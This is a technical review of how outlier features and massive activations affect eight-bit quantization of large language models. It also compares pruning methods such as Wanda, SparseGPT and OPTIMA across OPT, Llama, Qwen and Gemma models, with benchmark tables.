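The researchers traced the failure to outlier features, hidden dimensions with activations many times larger than the rest. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude reached at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. Other dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5, while the most common outlier in the 13B model had a median of −58.

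In the 6.7B model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions. The 13B model had seven such dimensions. When Dettmers and colleagues set these outlier dimensions to zero, perplexity rose by 600–1,000%, and the largest attention weight fell from about 40% to 20% on average. Zeroing seven random dimensions raised perplexity by about 0.1%. The model therefore depends heavily on a few dimensions that also greatly reduce the precision of all the others.

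LLM.int8() treats these dimensions separately. It uses 16 bits to multiply every dimension that contains a value above 6 and eight bits to multiply the rest, then adds the two results. In the four-number example, the 60 would stay in 16 bits and the factor for the other three would be 127/1.2, or about 106, which recovers 0.2 as 0.198. Only about 0.1% of dimensions need 16 bits, so the method still halves the memory. It preserved the accuracy of OPT models up to 175B. However, the split takes extra time, and BLOOM-176B ran slightly slower with LLM.int8() than in 16 bits on the same eight GPUs.

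Dettmers and colleagues described the spread of outliers as a sudden shift at about 6.7 billion parameters. Between a 6B model and a 6.7B model, the share of affected layers rose from 62% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rose from 28% to 75%. Other researchers took up the idea that outliers, and the problems they cause for quantization, emerge with scale.

The evidence for a size threshold is weaker than it sounds. The 6B model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7B model was one of Meta's, so they differed in much more than size. Among Meta's models alone, the jump lies between 2.7B and 6.7B, and the 1.3B model had more affected layers than the 2.7B one. Vector-wise quantization also raised perplexity by 40% in the smallest model but only 6% in the 6.7B model, so the harm did not simply increase with size.

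Dettmers and colleagues themselves found that the outliers spread gradually when they arranged the models by perplexity instead of size, and they suggested that size was one of several factors.

### Cohere's controlled experiment

OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B are almost the same size, but OPT-175B is very sensitive to eight-bit quantization, while BLOOM-176B loses little performance even with a simple method. Size can't explain this difference, but the two models, like OPT and Llama, differ in too many other ways for a comparison to identify the cause.

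Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, addressed this by training new models at the AI company Cohere. They kept a GPT-style architecture fixed and varied four choices:

- Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update.
- Dropout, which sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero during training.
- Gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update's gradient.
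- The 16-bit number format, fp16 or bf16.

The researchers began with 410M-parameter models, but quantization reduced performance so little that they switched to 6B models. They trained each 6B variant for up to 75,000 steps, rounded its weights and activations to eight bits with the vector-wise method, and measured the average percentage change in performance across eight tasks.

| Choice varied | Other settings | Change after quantization |
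|---|---|---|
| Weight decay: 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | bf16, no clipping | −0.09%, −0.26%, −1.36% |
| Gradient clipping: on, off | bf16, weight decay 0.001 | +0.41%, −1.36% |
| Dropout: 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | bf16, weight decay 0.1, clipping on | +0.32%, +0.31%, −0.27%, −0.57% |
| Format: bf16, fp16 | Weight decay 0.1, clipping on | +0.32%, −0.76% |
| Format: bf16, fp16 | Weight decay 0.01, clipping on | +0.77%, −1.73% |

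Strong weight decay, gradient clipping, little dropout and bf16 all made the models easier to quantize. Except for the variant with 80% dropout, the models had similar scores before quantization, so the ones that were harder to quantize were not simply worse models.

These effects are small, and some are close to the noise. Rounding is unlikely to make a model better, so the gains of up to 0.77% give a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. Most of the 0.76% loss for fp16 with strong weight decay comes from three questions on a 100-question test. The evidence of a loss is stronger for fp16 with weaker weight decay, where accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 57.3% to 53.0%.

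The activations differ more clearly between the formats. In one layer that Ahmadian and colleagues examined, the rounding error was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model. They also found that the error in the OPT model of similar size was 27.7 times as large as in their final 6B model.

They then trained models of 410M, 6B, 13B and 52B parameters to completion with the best settings, which were weight decay of 0.1, no dropout, clipping and bf16. The 52B model's average score was 77.3 before quantization and 77.4 after. OPT-66B, the nearest OPT model in size, lost about 42% on a similar set of tasks when quantized. The 52B result therefore refutes the claim that scale alone causes OPT's problem.

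The experiment doesn't show what caused the problem in OPT. Ahmadian and colleagues compared good and bad recipes only at 6B, where even the worst variant lost less than 2%, and they scaled up only the best one. Nobody trained a 52B model with fp16 and weak weight decay to see whether it would collapse, so size and recipe may well interact. Meta trained OPT-175B in fp16, the less favourable format, but it also clipped gradients, which helped in Cohere's models.

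None of the 6B variants had any outlier features by the definition in *LLM.int8()*. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered the threshold from 6 to 4.2, they found six, all in the fp16 variant with weak weight decay. Using a different rule, based on how far a value lies from the average, they found 55 outlier dimensions in the fully trained 410M model, which quantized well. They found no clear link between these counts and the damage from quantization, so their fragile models may have had a milder problem than OPT's, or a different one.

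This makes predictions from OPT unreliable for closed models. Accurate predictions would require knowing a model's training recipe as well as its size, and developers rarely publish either.

### Architecture and optimiser

Cohere's team had left the architecture alone. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, varied it, along with the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. They also replaced the fixed threshold with a measure that does not depend on the overall size of the activations. For each of the d hidden dimensions, they take the root mean square of its activations, s, and compute the kurtosis:

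Kurtosis = (average of s⁴) / (average of s²)²

The result ranges from 1, when all dimensions are equally large, to d, the number of dimensions, when all but one are zero. Four dimensions with sizes 1, 1, 1 and 60 give 3.99, almost the maximum of 4.

Earlier work attributed outliers to the learned scales in LayerNorm. He et al. trained models with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm, and with RMSNorm without learned scales. Kurtosis rose by more than four orders of magnitude in all of them, and was highest in the version without learned scales. Switching from OPT's LayerNorm to Llama's RMSNorm therefore doesn't remove the problem. Ahmadian et al. had already found that all these scales were exactly 1 in the 6B-class OPT model, so they could not have been amplifying anything.

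Removing most normalisation did help. The Outlier Protected block keeps it only for the queries and keys inside attention, where it is meant to stop heads from concentrating on a single token. The block also scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream. At 1.2B parameters, it matched a standard model's perplexity of 13.9. In a 7B test with 6 billion training tokens, its kurtosis peaked below 10, while the standard model's exceeded 600.

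The optimiser mattered as well. Adam, the usual choice, gives every weight its own step size. SOAP does the same after rotating the weights into a different set of coordinates, so large updates are less likely to pile up in single dimensions. The team trained models with OPT's 125M design and rounded weights and activations to eight bits:

| Block and optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
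|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Adam | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected, Adam | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Outlier Protected, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The SOAP models were also trained with a higher learning rate and no dropout, so they differ from the Adam models in more than the optimiser. Still, severe quantization damage in a 125M model is further evidence against a threshold at 6.7B.

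Cohere found that more dropout made quantization worse in its 6B models, but in the standard 125M model, removing dropout raised kurtosis from 25.6 to 46.7 and perplexity after quantization from 63.4 to 105.9. The perplexities varied a lot between repeats of the rounding, so the kurtosis figures are the better evidence. Reducing dropout is probably not a general way to avoid outliers.

### Massive activations in Llama

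Llama models also have a much larger and much rarer kind of extreme value. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one hidden state of Llama 2 7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 activations were massive, always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

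An outlier feature, by contrast, is large at most token positions. The researchers applied the *LLM.int8()* definition to Llama 2 and found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of them in the dimensions with massive activations. Meta trained Llama 2 in bf16, so bf16 alone does not prevent outlier features, although it helped in Cohere's experiment.

If each token has its own scaling factor, a massive activation should reduce precision only for that token, while an outlier feature should reduce it for nearly all tokens. If a whole text shares one factor, a value of 2,622 would cause all values smaller than about 10 in magnitude to round to zero.

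When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in one layer of Llama 2 7B, the model's perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity. When they replaced them with their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The values thus hardly depend on the text, and the model uses them as constants.

These constants are connected to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is useful to it, and in many models most of that unneeded attention goes to the first token. In Llama 2 7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after those activations appear.

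Massive activations are common across model families. Sun and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Mistral, Falcon and Phi-2, among others. The affected tokens differ by model. GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B have them only at the first token, while Llama 2 70B also has them at punctuation and words such as "and" and "of". *House of Cards* (2024) reports them at the starting token of Llama 3 8B.

The way these large activations arise may be less general. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's feed-forward block adds the huge values to the residual stream, and the 31st layer's block cancels them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign. For the affected tokens, the smooth function in SwiGLU passes its input through almost unchanged. Each neuron's output is then roughly the product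 of two weighted sums of the same input, so doubling both sums roughly quadruples the output.

GPT-2 has no SwiGLU, so large activations must be able to arise in at least one other way. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier 2026 explanation relies on a condition that holds in only a few models. The paper proposes a simpler trigger, a single dimension in the input to the feed-forward layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, that dimension averages about 8.8 at the affected tokens but triggers activations of around 400.

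### Designs that avoid the large values

If heads create sinks because they have to attend to something, a designer can give them another way to do nothing. Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned key and a learned value to every head in a small GPT-2 model, as if there were an extra token that is always present. If a head gives two ordinary tokens a score of 0 each, both normally get a weight of 50%. With an extra entry that scores 4, they get about 2% each and the extra entry gets the remaining 96%. The altered model performed as well as the ordinary one and had no massive activations. OpenAI's gpt-oss models similarly add a learned number for each head to the sum that normalises the attention weights.

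Gated attention lets a head shrink its output instead. In the version that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested for Alibaba's Qwen team, the model computes a gate between 0 and 1 from the current token and multiplies the head's output by it:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here Y is the head's output, X is the normalised hidden state of the current token, W is a matrix of learned weights, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In a 15B mixture-of-experts model, the gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average of each layer's largest activation from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and running time increased by less than 2%.

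Qiu and colleagues' results with some of the other gates show that attention sinks can exist without very large activations. When all heads shared one gate, the largest activations fell to 286, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing the normalisation, which suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

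Smaller activations should make a model easier to quantize, but adding a gate to attention does not guarantee that the model will quantize well. He and colleagues included an older form of gated attention in their comparison of 125M-parameter models. With the default settings, eight-bit quantization raised the gated model's perplexity only from 15.63 to 16.2. After they removed dropout, quantization raised it from 15.08 to 18.7.

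Developers have since added gates to much larger models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a form of linear attention in the other 69. Its developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. Rizwan and colleagues tried the gate in models of about one million parameters and could not reproduce the drop in attention to the first token, so here too very small models are a poor guide to larger ones.

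## Removing individual weights from OPT and from Llama

The outlier features that make OPT hard to quantize also matter for pruning. A small weight that multiplies a very large input can contribute more to a layer's output than a large weight with a small input, so deleting the smallest weights can badly degrade the model. Two methods from 2023, SparseGPT and Wanda, take the inputs into account and can remove half of a model's weights without retraining it. The SparseGPT paper reports tests mainly on OPT, and the Wanda paper mainly on Llama.

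### Choosing weights one layer at a time

Nobody can search through every way of deleting half the weights in a large model, so researchers prune one layer at a time. They run sample text through the model and record the inputs X that reach a weight matrix W. They then look for a mask M, which has a 0 for every weight to delete and a 1 for every weight to keep, and for new values Ŵ of the weights they keep. The goal is to minimise

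‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is the squared difference between the old and new outputs, added up over the sample text. After pruning one layer, the researchers recompute the inputs to the next.

Finding the best M and Ŵ together is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact solution for matrices of this size, so all the methods below are approximations. The usual sample is 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. Researchers leave the input embeddings and the final output layer unchanged and prune the matrices in between, which hold about 99% of the parameters.

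Magnitude pruning ignores the sample text and deletes the smallest weights. Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, gives the weight from input j to output i the score

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all sample tokens. For each output, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged.

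In one example, an output has four inputs and the sample is one token, so each norm is the absolute value of the input. Half the weights must be removed.

| Weight | Input | Weight × input | Wanda score | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Keeps | Keeps |
| −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | Keeps | Deletes |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Deletes | Deletes |
| 0.1 | 60 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Deletes | Keeps |

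The original output is 7.1. Magnitude pruning reduces it to 0.3, while Wanda gives 6.9.

### SparseGPT's weight update

SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones. This is possible because many inputs rise and fall together. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, start from a formula that dates back to 1993. Let H = XXᵀ, a matrix whose entries are the products of each pair of inputs, added up over the sample. If weight w_m is deleted, the best change to the weights of the same output, δ, and the error that remains, ε, are

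δ = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) · H⁻¹_:,m  and  ε = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

where H⁻¹_:,m is column m of the inverse of H.

Suppose an output has two weights, 0.6 and 0.4, and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so the two inputs are strongly related. Deleting the 0.4 without adjusting the other weight causes an error of 0.16. The formula raises the 0.6 to 0.92, which cuts the error to about 0.058.

Applying this exactly would take far too long, because each row of the matrix keeps a different set of weights and needs its own inverse. Frantar and Alistarh go through the columns from left to right and adjust only the weights to the right of a deleted one, so all rows can share one series of inverses. The method uses the error ε to choose which weights to delete, 128 columns at a time. It prunes OPT-175B in about four hours on one GPU.

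Wanda's score simplifies this. If one ignores the relations between inputs and keeps only the diagonal of H, ε becomes the square of Wanda's score. This makes Wanda's score much faster to compute than SparseGPT's. For the 65B Llama 1 model, Sun and colleagues computed the scores in 5.6 seconds with Wanda and 1,353 seconds with SparseGPT.

### Results at 50% sparsity

The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, before and after deleting half the weights. The figures for the two largest OPT models come from Frantar and Alistarh, and the rest come from Sun and colleagues. The last column compares the SparseGPT result with the original model's.

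| Model | Original | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda | Change with SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.66 | 7,000 | 37.07 | 38.96 | +34% |
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 10,000 | 17.44 | 19.12 | +19% |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 90,000 | 11.57 | 11.94 | +7% |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 20,000 | 11.19 | 11.42 | +10% |
| OPT-66B | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 | – | 0% |
| OPT-175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | – | −2% |
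| BLOOM-560M | 22.42 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 28.92 | 30.74 | +29% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 11.37 | 2 × 10⁶ | 13.96 | 13.55 | +23% |
| Pythia-12B | 8.59 | 300,000 | 11.02 | 11.27 | +28% |
| Llama 1 7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 | +27% |
| Llama 1 13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.21 | 6.15 | +22% |
| Llama 1 30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.31 | 5.24 | +11% |
| Llama 1 65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 | +28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.51 | 6.42 | +27% |
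| Llama 2 13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.63 | 5.56 | +23% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 | +28% |

Magnitude pruning makes the OPT, BLOOM and Pythia models here unusable. A model that guessed uniformly over OPT's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 50,000, and the pruned OPT-6.7B does worse. The Llama models get worse but still work. On OPT-13B, magnitude pruning fails at just 20% sparsity, with a perplexity of about 9,000. Someone who had tried the method only on Llama 2 13B would miss this failure and think the method mediocre.

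The exact size of these failures means little. Frantar and Alistarh report a perplexity of 193 for OPT-125M after magnitude pruning, while the paper behind the table reports 7,000, even though the two papers nearly agree on SparseGPT's result for the same model.

Magnitude pruning works poorly partly because it compares weights whose inputs have very different sizes. Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 1 7B by ranking each weight only against others that multiply the same input. Perplexity after pruning fell from 17.29 to 8.86, although the method still used only the weights. The difference in input sizes doesn't explain why OPT fares so much worse than Llama, since Llama 2 has outlier features too.

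The ranking of the two better methods also depends on the model family. SparseGPT beats Wanda on all six OPT sizes that Sun and colleagues tested. On BLOOM, Wanda is ahead at 3B and 7.1B but behind at the smaller sizes. The methods are nearly tied on Llama 1 and 2, so SparseGPT's weight update seems to bring no benefit on those models. Researchers who tested only Llama could easily have concluded that the update was unnecessary.

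### Do larger models lose less?

Frantar and Alistarh found that larger OPT models lost less when weights were removed, and suspected that this was because large models have more parameters than they need. In the table, the change falls from +34% at 125M parameters to −2% at 175B.

The advantage of larger models disappears in Llama, where the largest Llama 1 and Llama 2 models lose as much as the smallest, measured by the percentage change in perplexity. This measure is fair because equal percentage changes in perplexity mean equal increases in average loss. The exception is Llama 1 30B, whose perplexity rises by only 11%, but this may be a quirk of one measurement. A separate test on web text by Jin and colleagues, discussed below, found a rise of 19% for that model and 18% for the 13B model. The same test found rises of 8% for OPT-13B and 5% for OPT-30B.

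One possible reason is that the largest OPT models, which were trained on by far the fewest tokens per parameter, had the most redundant weights. That fits Frantar and Alistarh's suspicion, but OPT and Llama differ in too many other ways for these results to confirm it.

Accuracy, however, fell much less in the larger Llama models. Pruning with Wanda lowered average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks by 5.8 points for Llama 1 7B but only 0.3 for the 65B model. For Llama 2, the loss was 3.5 points at 7B and less than 0.1 at 70B. A model answers correctly as long as it ranks the right option above the others. In large models, the right option may often have a wide enough lead to lose much of its probability and still rank first.

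So "larger models are easier to prune" holds for OPT on perplexity and for Llama on multiple-choice accuracy, but not for Llama on perplexity.

### Recalling facts and learning from the prompt

An average score can also hide the loss of one ability. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared how pruning OPT-13B, OPT-30B and two Llama 1 models of similar size affected the models' ability to recall facts from training and their ability to use information in the prompt.

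To test recall from memory, the researchers asked trivia questions with no supporting text. To test the use of supplied text, they gave the model a passage containing the answer, such as a statement that Jack Higgins wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, followed by a question about the book's author. A model could still answer that from memory, so another test used passages with made-up answers that contradicted the facts.

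In the hardest tests, which involved no facts, the researchers drew a random rule for classifying lists of four whole numbers, showed the model 32 labeled examples, and asked it to classify a new list. They found the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the original model's.

| Task | OPT and Llama, SparseGPT | OPT and Llama, Wanda | Pythia-12B, SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
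| Trivia without a passage | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Trivia with a passage | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Learning a linear rule from examples | 60% | 50% | 50% |

With SparseGPT, models still followed the made-up passages at 70% sparsity. The order is the same for both methods and in Pythia, but Pythia reaches each limit at lower sparsity. The order is therefore one of the better-supported general findings about pruning, though the exact limits vary.

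The 5% rule somewhat exaggerates the difference. A model that guesses on a two-way sorting task gets 50%, so a fall from 70% to 66.5% counts as only 5% but removes more than a sixth of its accuracy above chance. Guessing earns almost nothing on trivia questions or the passage tests, yet models can be pruned more before they fail the 5% rule on the passage tests than on plain recall.

Perplexity was a poor indicator of the lost facts. At 30% sparsity, recall was already at the 5% limit, but perplexity on web text had risen by at most 0.2 in each of the four main models.

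Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared OPT models of different sizes without pruning them. Going from 30B to 13B parameters lowered accuracy on trivia questions without a passage by more than 5%, but even the 6.7B model stayed within 5% of the 30B one when given a passage. They suggest that storing more facts takes more parameters, while a fairly small set of weights is enough for learning from a prompt. In Llama 1 13B, pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights hurt recall more than pruning 60% of the attention weights, but the two affected rule learning about equally.

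### Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen

Results from Llama 2 were a poor guide to Llama 3. In *OPTISHEAR*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights from both with the same methods. Wanda raised perplexity by 28% in Llama 2 7B and 82% in Llama 3 8B, and lowered the average score on seven multiple-choice tasks by 3.8 and 14.6 points respectively. Magnitude pruning raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity from 5.80 to 73.93, doing far more damage than it did to earlier Llama models.

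By contrast, magnitude pruning did slightly better than Wanda on Mistral 7B, which has a Llama-style design, with a perplexity of 7.14 compared with 7.24. On the instruction-tuned version, it beat both Wanda and SparseGPT on perplexity and on the multiple-choice average.

Liu and colleagues argue that no single scoring rule suits every model, because weights and inputs are distributed differently from one model to another. Their program searches for a rule for each model by applying functions such as the square root or the logarithm to the size of the weight and the norm of the input. It judges each candidate by how much removing weights by that rule changes the final layer's output. For an 8B model, a search takes 350 trials of less than 16 seconds each. Compared with Wanda, the search lowered perplexity from 10.57 to 9.23 on Llama 3 8B, but only from 6.47 to 6.35 on Llama 2 7B.

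*Z-Pruner* (Bhuiyan, Adib and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula for OPT models and another for all others. This may improve the results, but it is unclear which formula to use for a new model family.

*OPTIMA* (Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing method to choose which weights to delete, then improves how the remaining weights are updated. SparseGPT adjusts only the weights to the right of a deleted one. OPTIMA adjusts all the remaining weights for an output together, by solving a small optimisation problem for each output to within a set tolerance. The problems for one weight matrix all share the same H, so a GPU can solve many at once.

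The next table shows average accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks when Wanda removes half the weights, with and without OPTIMA's update. The last column gives the change in WikiText perplexity relative to Wanda alone.

| Model | Original accuracy | Wanda | Wanda with OPTIMA | Perplexity change with Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.1% | 40.0% | 41.3% | +141% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 50.0% | 51.4% | +65% |
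| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 55.7% | 56.7% | +65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% | +103% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 49.1% | 42.2% | 44.0% | +133% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.2% | 50.3% | 50.1% | +377% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.8% | 49.8% | 50.6% | +56% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.5% | 54.0% | 55.3% | +42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.2% | 60.0% | 60.8% | +26% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 67.8% | 64.9% | 65.0% | +38% |

Llama 3.1 8B loses almost twice as many accuracy points as Qwen 2.5 7B, which is nearly the same size. The effect of scale again depends on the measure, since Llama 3.1 70B loses much less accuracy than the 8B model but its perplexity doubles. Nothing like this happened to OPT-175B, so a forecast for a large closed model would depend heavily on which open model it was based on.

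SparseGPT's update helps again on Llama 3.2 1B, where SparseGPT reaches a perplexity of 18.84, against 23.51 for Wanda. The two methods had nearly tied on Llama 1 and 2.

OPTIMA's gains are smaller on Qwen 2.5 than on the Llama and Gemma models. Across three ways of choosing which weights to remove, it added an average of 0.61 points on Llama and Gemma at 50% sparsity and 0.37 on Qwen 2.5. At 60% sparsity, the averages were 1.01 and 0.81. Many of the individual gains are close in size to the noise. When Mozaffari and colleagues repeated one test with five different samples of text, the results had a standard deviation of up to 0.18 points.

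The gap between families is wider for 2:4 sparsity, a pattern in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Some Nvidia chips can skip these zeros. Mozaffari and colleagues applied the pattern only to the feed-forward layers, because models with 1B to 8B parameters had given nearly random answers when it was extended to attention. OPTIMA still gained an average of 0.56 points on Llama and Gemma, but it lost 0.22 on Qwen 2.5. The largest losses were at 7B, where all three ways of choosing which weights to remove lost between 2.8 and 3.3 points.

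2:4 sparsity damaged Llama models much more than the OPT results had suggested. With the pattern applied to attention as well, SparseGPT raised perplexity by only 5% in OPT-175B and 31% in OPT-6.7B. The rise was 99% in Llama 2 7B, and in Liu and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 8B, perplexity roughly quadrupled, from 5.80 to 23.43.

OPTIMA is also slow. It takes 40 hours to prune Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU, while Wanda takes 50 seconds to choose which weights to remove. For the 70B model, about 350 hours of computation yielded a gain of 0.3 points.

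### Losses that the usual tests miss

Most pruning papers report perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy, and neither requires the model to generate text. A perplexity test gives the model the correct text up to each token, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. A multiple-choice test usually just compares the probabilities the model assigns to a few given answers.

An update can worsen perplexity while improving accuracy, or the reverse. With weights selected by Wanda in a 2:4 pattern, OPTIMA's update raised the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B from 30.43 to 48.23 while accuracy improved by 3.2 points. In Gemma 3 1B, perplexity fell from 60.74 to 23.25 and accuracy dropped by 1.1 points. Mozaffari and colleagues give more weight to accuracy, partly because perplexity averages over tokens, so gains on some can hide losses on others. This is reasonable, but accuracy also misses some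 losses.

Liu and colleagues also tested their pruned models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The table shows the percentage solved before and after removing half the weights.

| Model | Original | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 2.1% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% | 22.7% |
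| Llama 3 8B | 52.4% | 2.0% | 21.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.5% | 1.3% | 49.2% | 32.7% |

Llama 3 8B pruned with Wanda keeps 77% of its average multiple-choice score but only a fifth of its GSM8K score. Multiple-choice scores include points from guessing, which exaggerates the contrast, but the drop on GSM8K is still large, from half of the problems solved to a tenth.

The clearest case is Mistral 7B, which had better perplexity after magnitude pruning than after Wanda and lost only 2.8 points on the multiple-choice tasks. On GSM8K, however, the magnitude-pruned model lost more than half its score and fell well behind the Wanda version. Anyone choosing between the two methods by perplexity and those multiple-choice tasks would have picked the worse one for arithmetic.

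For GSM8K, Liu and colleagues used ten of its training questions as sample text instead of web passages, so the SparseGPT and Wanda models in this table differ from those behind the perplexity figures. This choice probably helped both methods. Magnitude pruning uses no sample text, so the choice did not contribute to the drop in Mistral's score under that method.

It makes sense that longer answers suffer more. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets eight steps in a row right about 66% of the time. At 90% per step, this falls to 43%. Reasoning models, which write much longer solutions, could be even more fragile, although they can also correct their mistakes. The results on GSM8K are too narrow to show whether they are.

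The objection therefore seriously weakens claims that a pruned model is "as good as" the original. It weakens the comparison between families less, because Llama 3 also loses more than Llama 2 on GSM8K.

### Llama 3.2 and retraining after pruning

Deleting scattered weights reduces memory by less than the fraction of weights deleted, because the software has to record where the remaining weights are. This takes one extra bit per position, so a model with half its weights deleted and the rest stored in four bits needs 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 bits per original weight. This was still worthwhile for OPT-175B, for which Frantar and Alistarh measured a perplexity of 8.29, against 8.68 for an unpruned model stored in three bits. The gain in speed is also modest. In Sun and colleagues' test, 2:4 sparsity made Llama 1 7B about 1.24 times as fast overall.

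Meta used a different kind of pruning for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which it released in September 2024 for phones and other small devices. It removed whole parts of the network from Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting smaller models have no scattered zeros, so ordinary chips can run them without special software. Meta then trained them at length, using the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. Pruning is therefore used in released models, but these models provide little evidence about whether SparseGPT or Wanda would be good enough for a product without further training.

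Retraining can repair much of the damage from deleting individual weights as well. Sun and colleagues trained a half-pruned Llama 1 7B on web text for up to three days on four GPUs, keeping the deleted weights at zero. Perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98, close to the original 5.68, and the model regained about two thirds of its lost multiple-choice accuracy. The amount of text matters a great deal. When Mozaffari and colleagues retrained Llama 3.2 1B on only the 128 passages they had used for pruning, accuracy rose by at most 0.17 points, and after 64 steps the model had begun to deteriorate.

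Meta had already pruned Llama 3.2 1B once before releasing it. Further pruning raises its perplexity much more than pruning raises that of Llama 3.1 8B, which could be because the 1B model is smaller or because Meta had already removed the parts it needed least.

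## Removing whole layers and whole experts

Deleting whole layers makes a model faster on any chip, which deleting scattered weights does not. Researchers have deleted a quarter or more of the layers in dense models such as Llama 2 and kept nearly the original score on a multiple-choice test. In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can delete whole experts instead, but the results depend much more on the text used to choose which experts to delete.

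### Why a model can work without some of its layers

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector that leaves the last of L layers is a sum:

x_L = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

Here x₀ is the token's starting vector, x_ℓ is the vector that enters layer ℓ, and f_ℓ(x_ℓ) is what that layer adds. Deleting layer 20 removes one term, and layer 21 then receives the vector that used to enter layer 20. If layer 20 added little, that vector is close to the one layer 21 received before. Early layers are riskier to delete because every later layer then receives a slightly wrong input.

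Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, turned this into a way of choosing which layers to delete. To remove n layers in a row, they measure the angle between the vector entering layer ℓ and the vector entering layer ℓ + n:

d = (1/π) · arccos( x_ℓ · x_{ℓ+n} / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_{ℓ+n}‖) )

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. The researchers measure it at the last token of each passage, because only that token's vector can depend on the whole text, and average it over many passages. They then delete the block with the smallest average distance.

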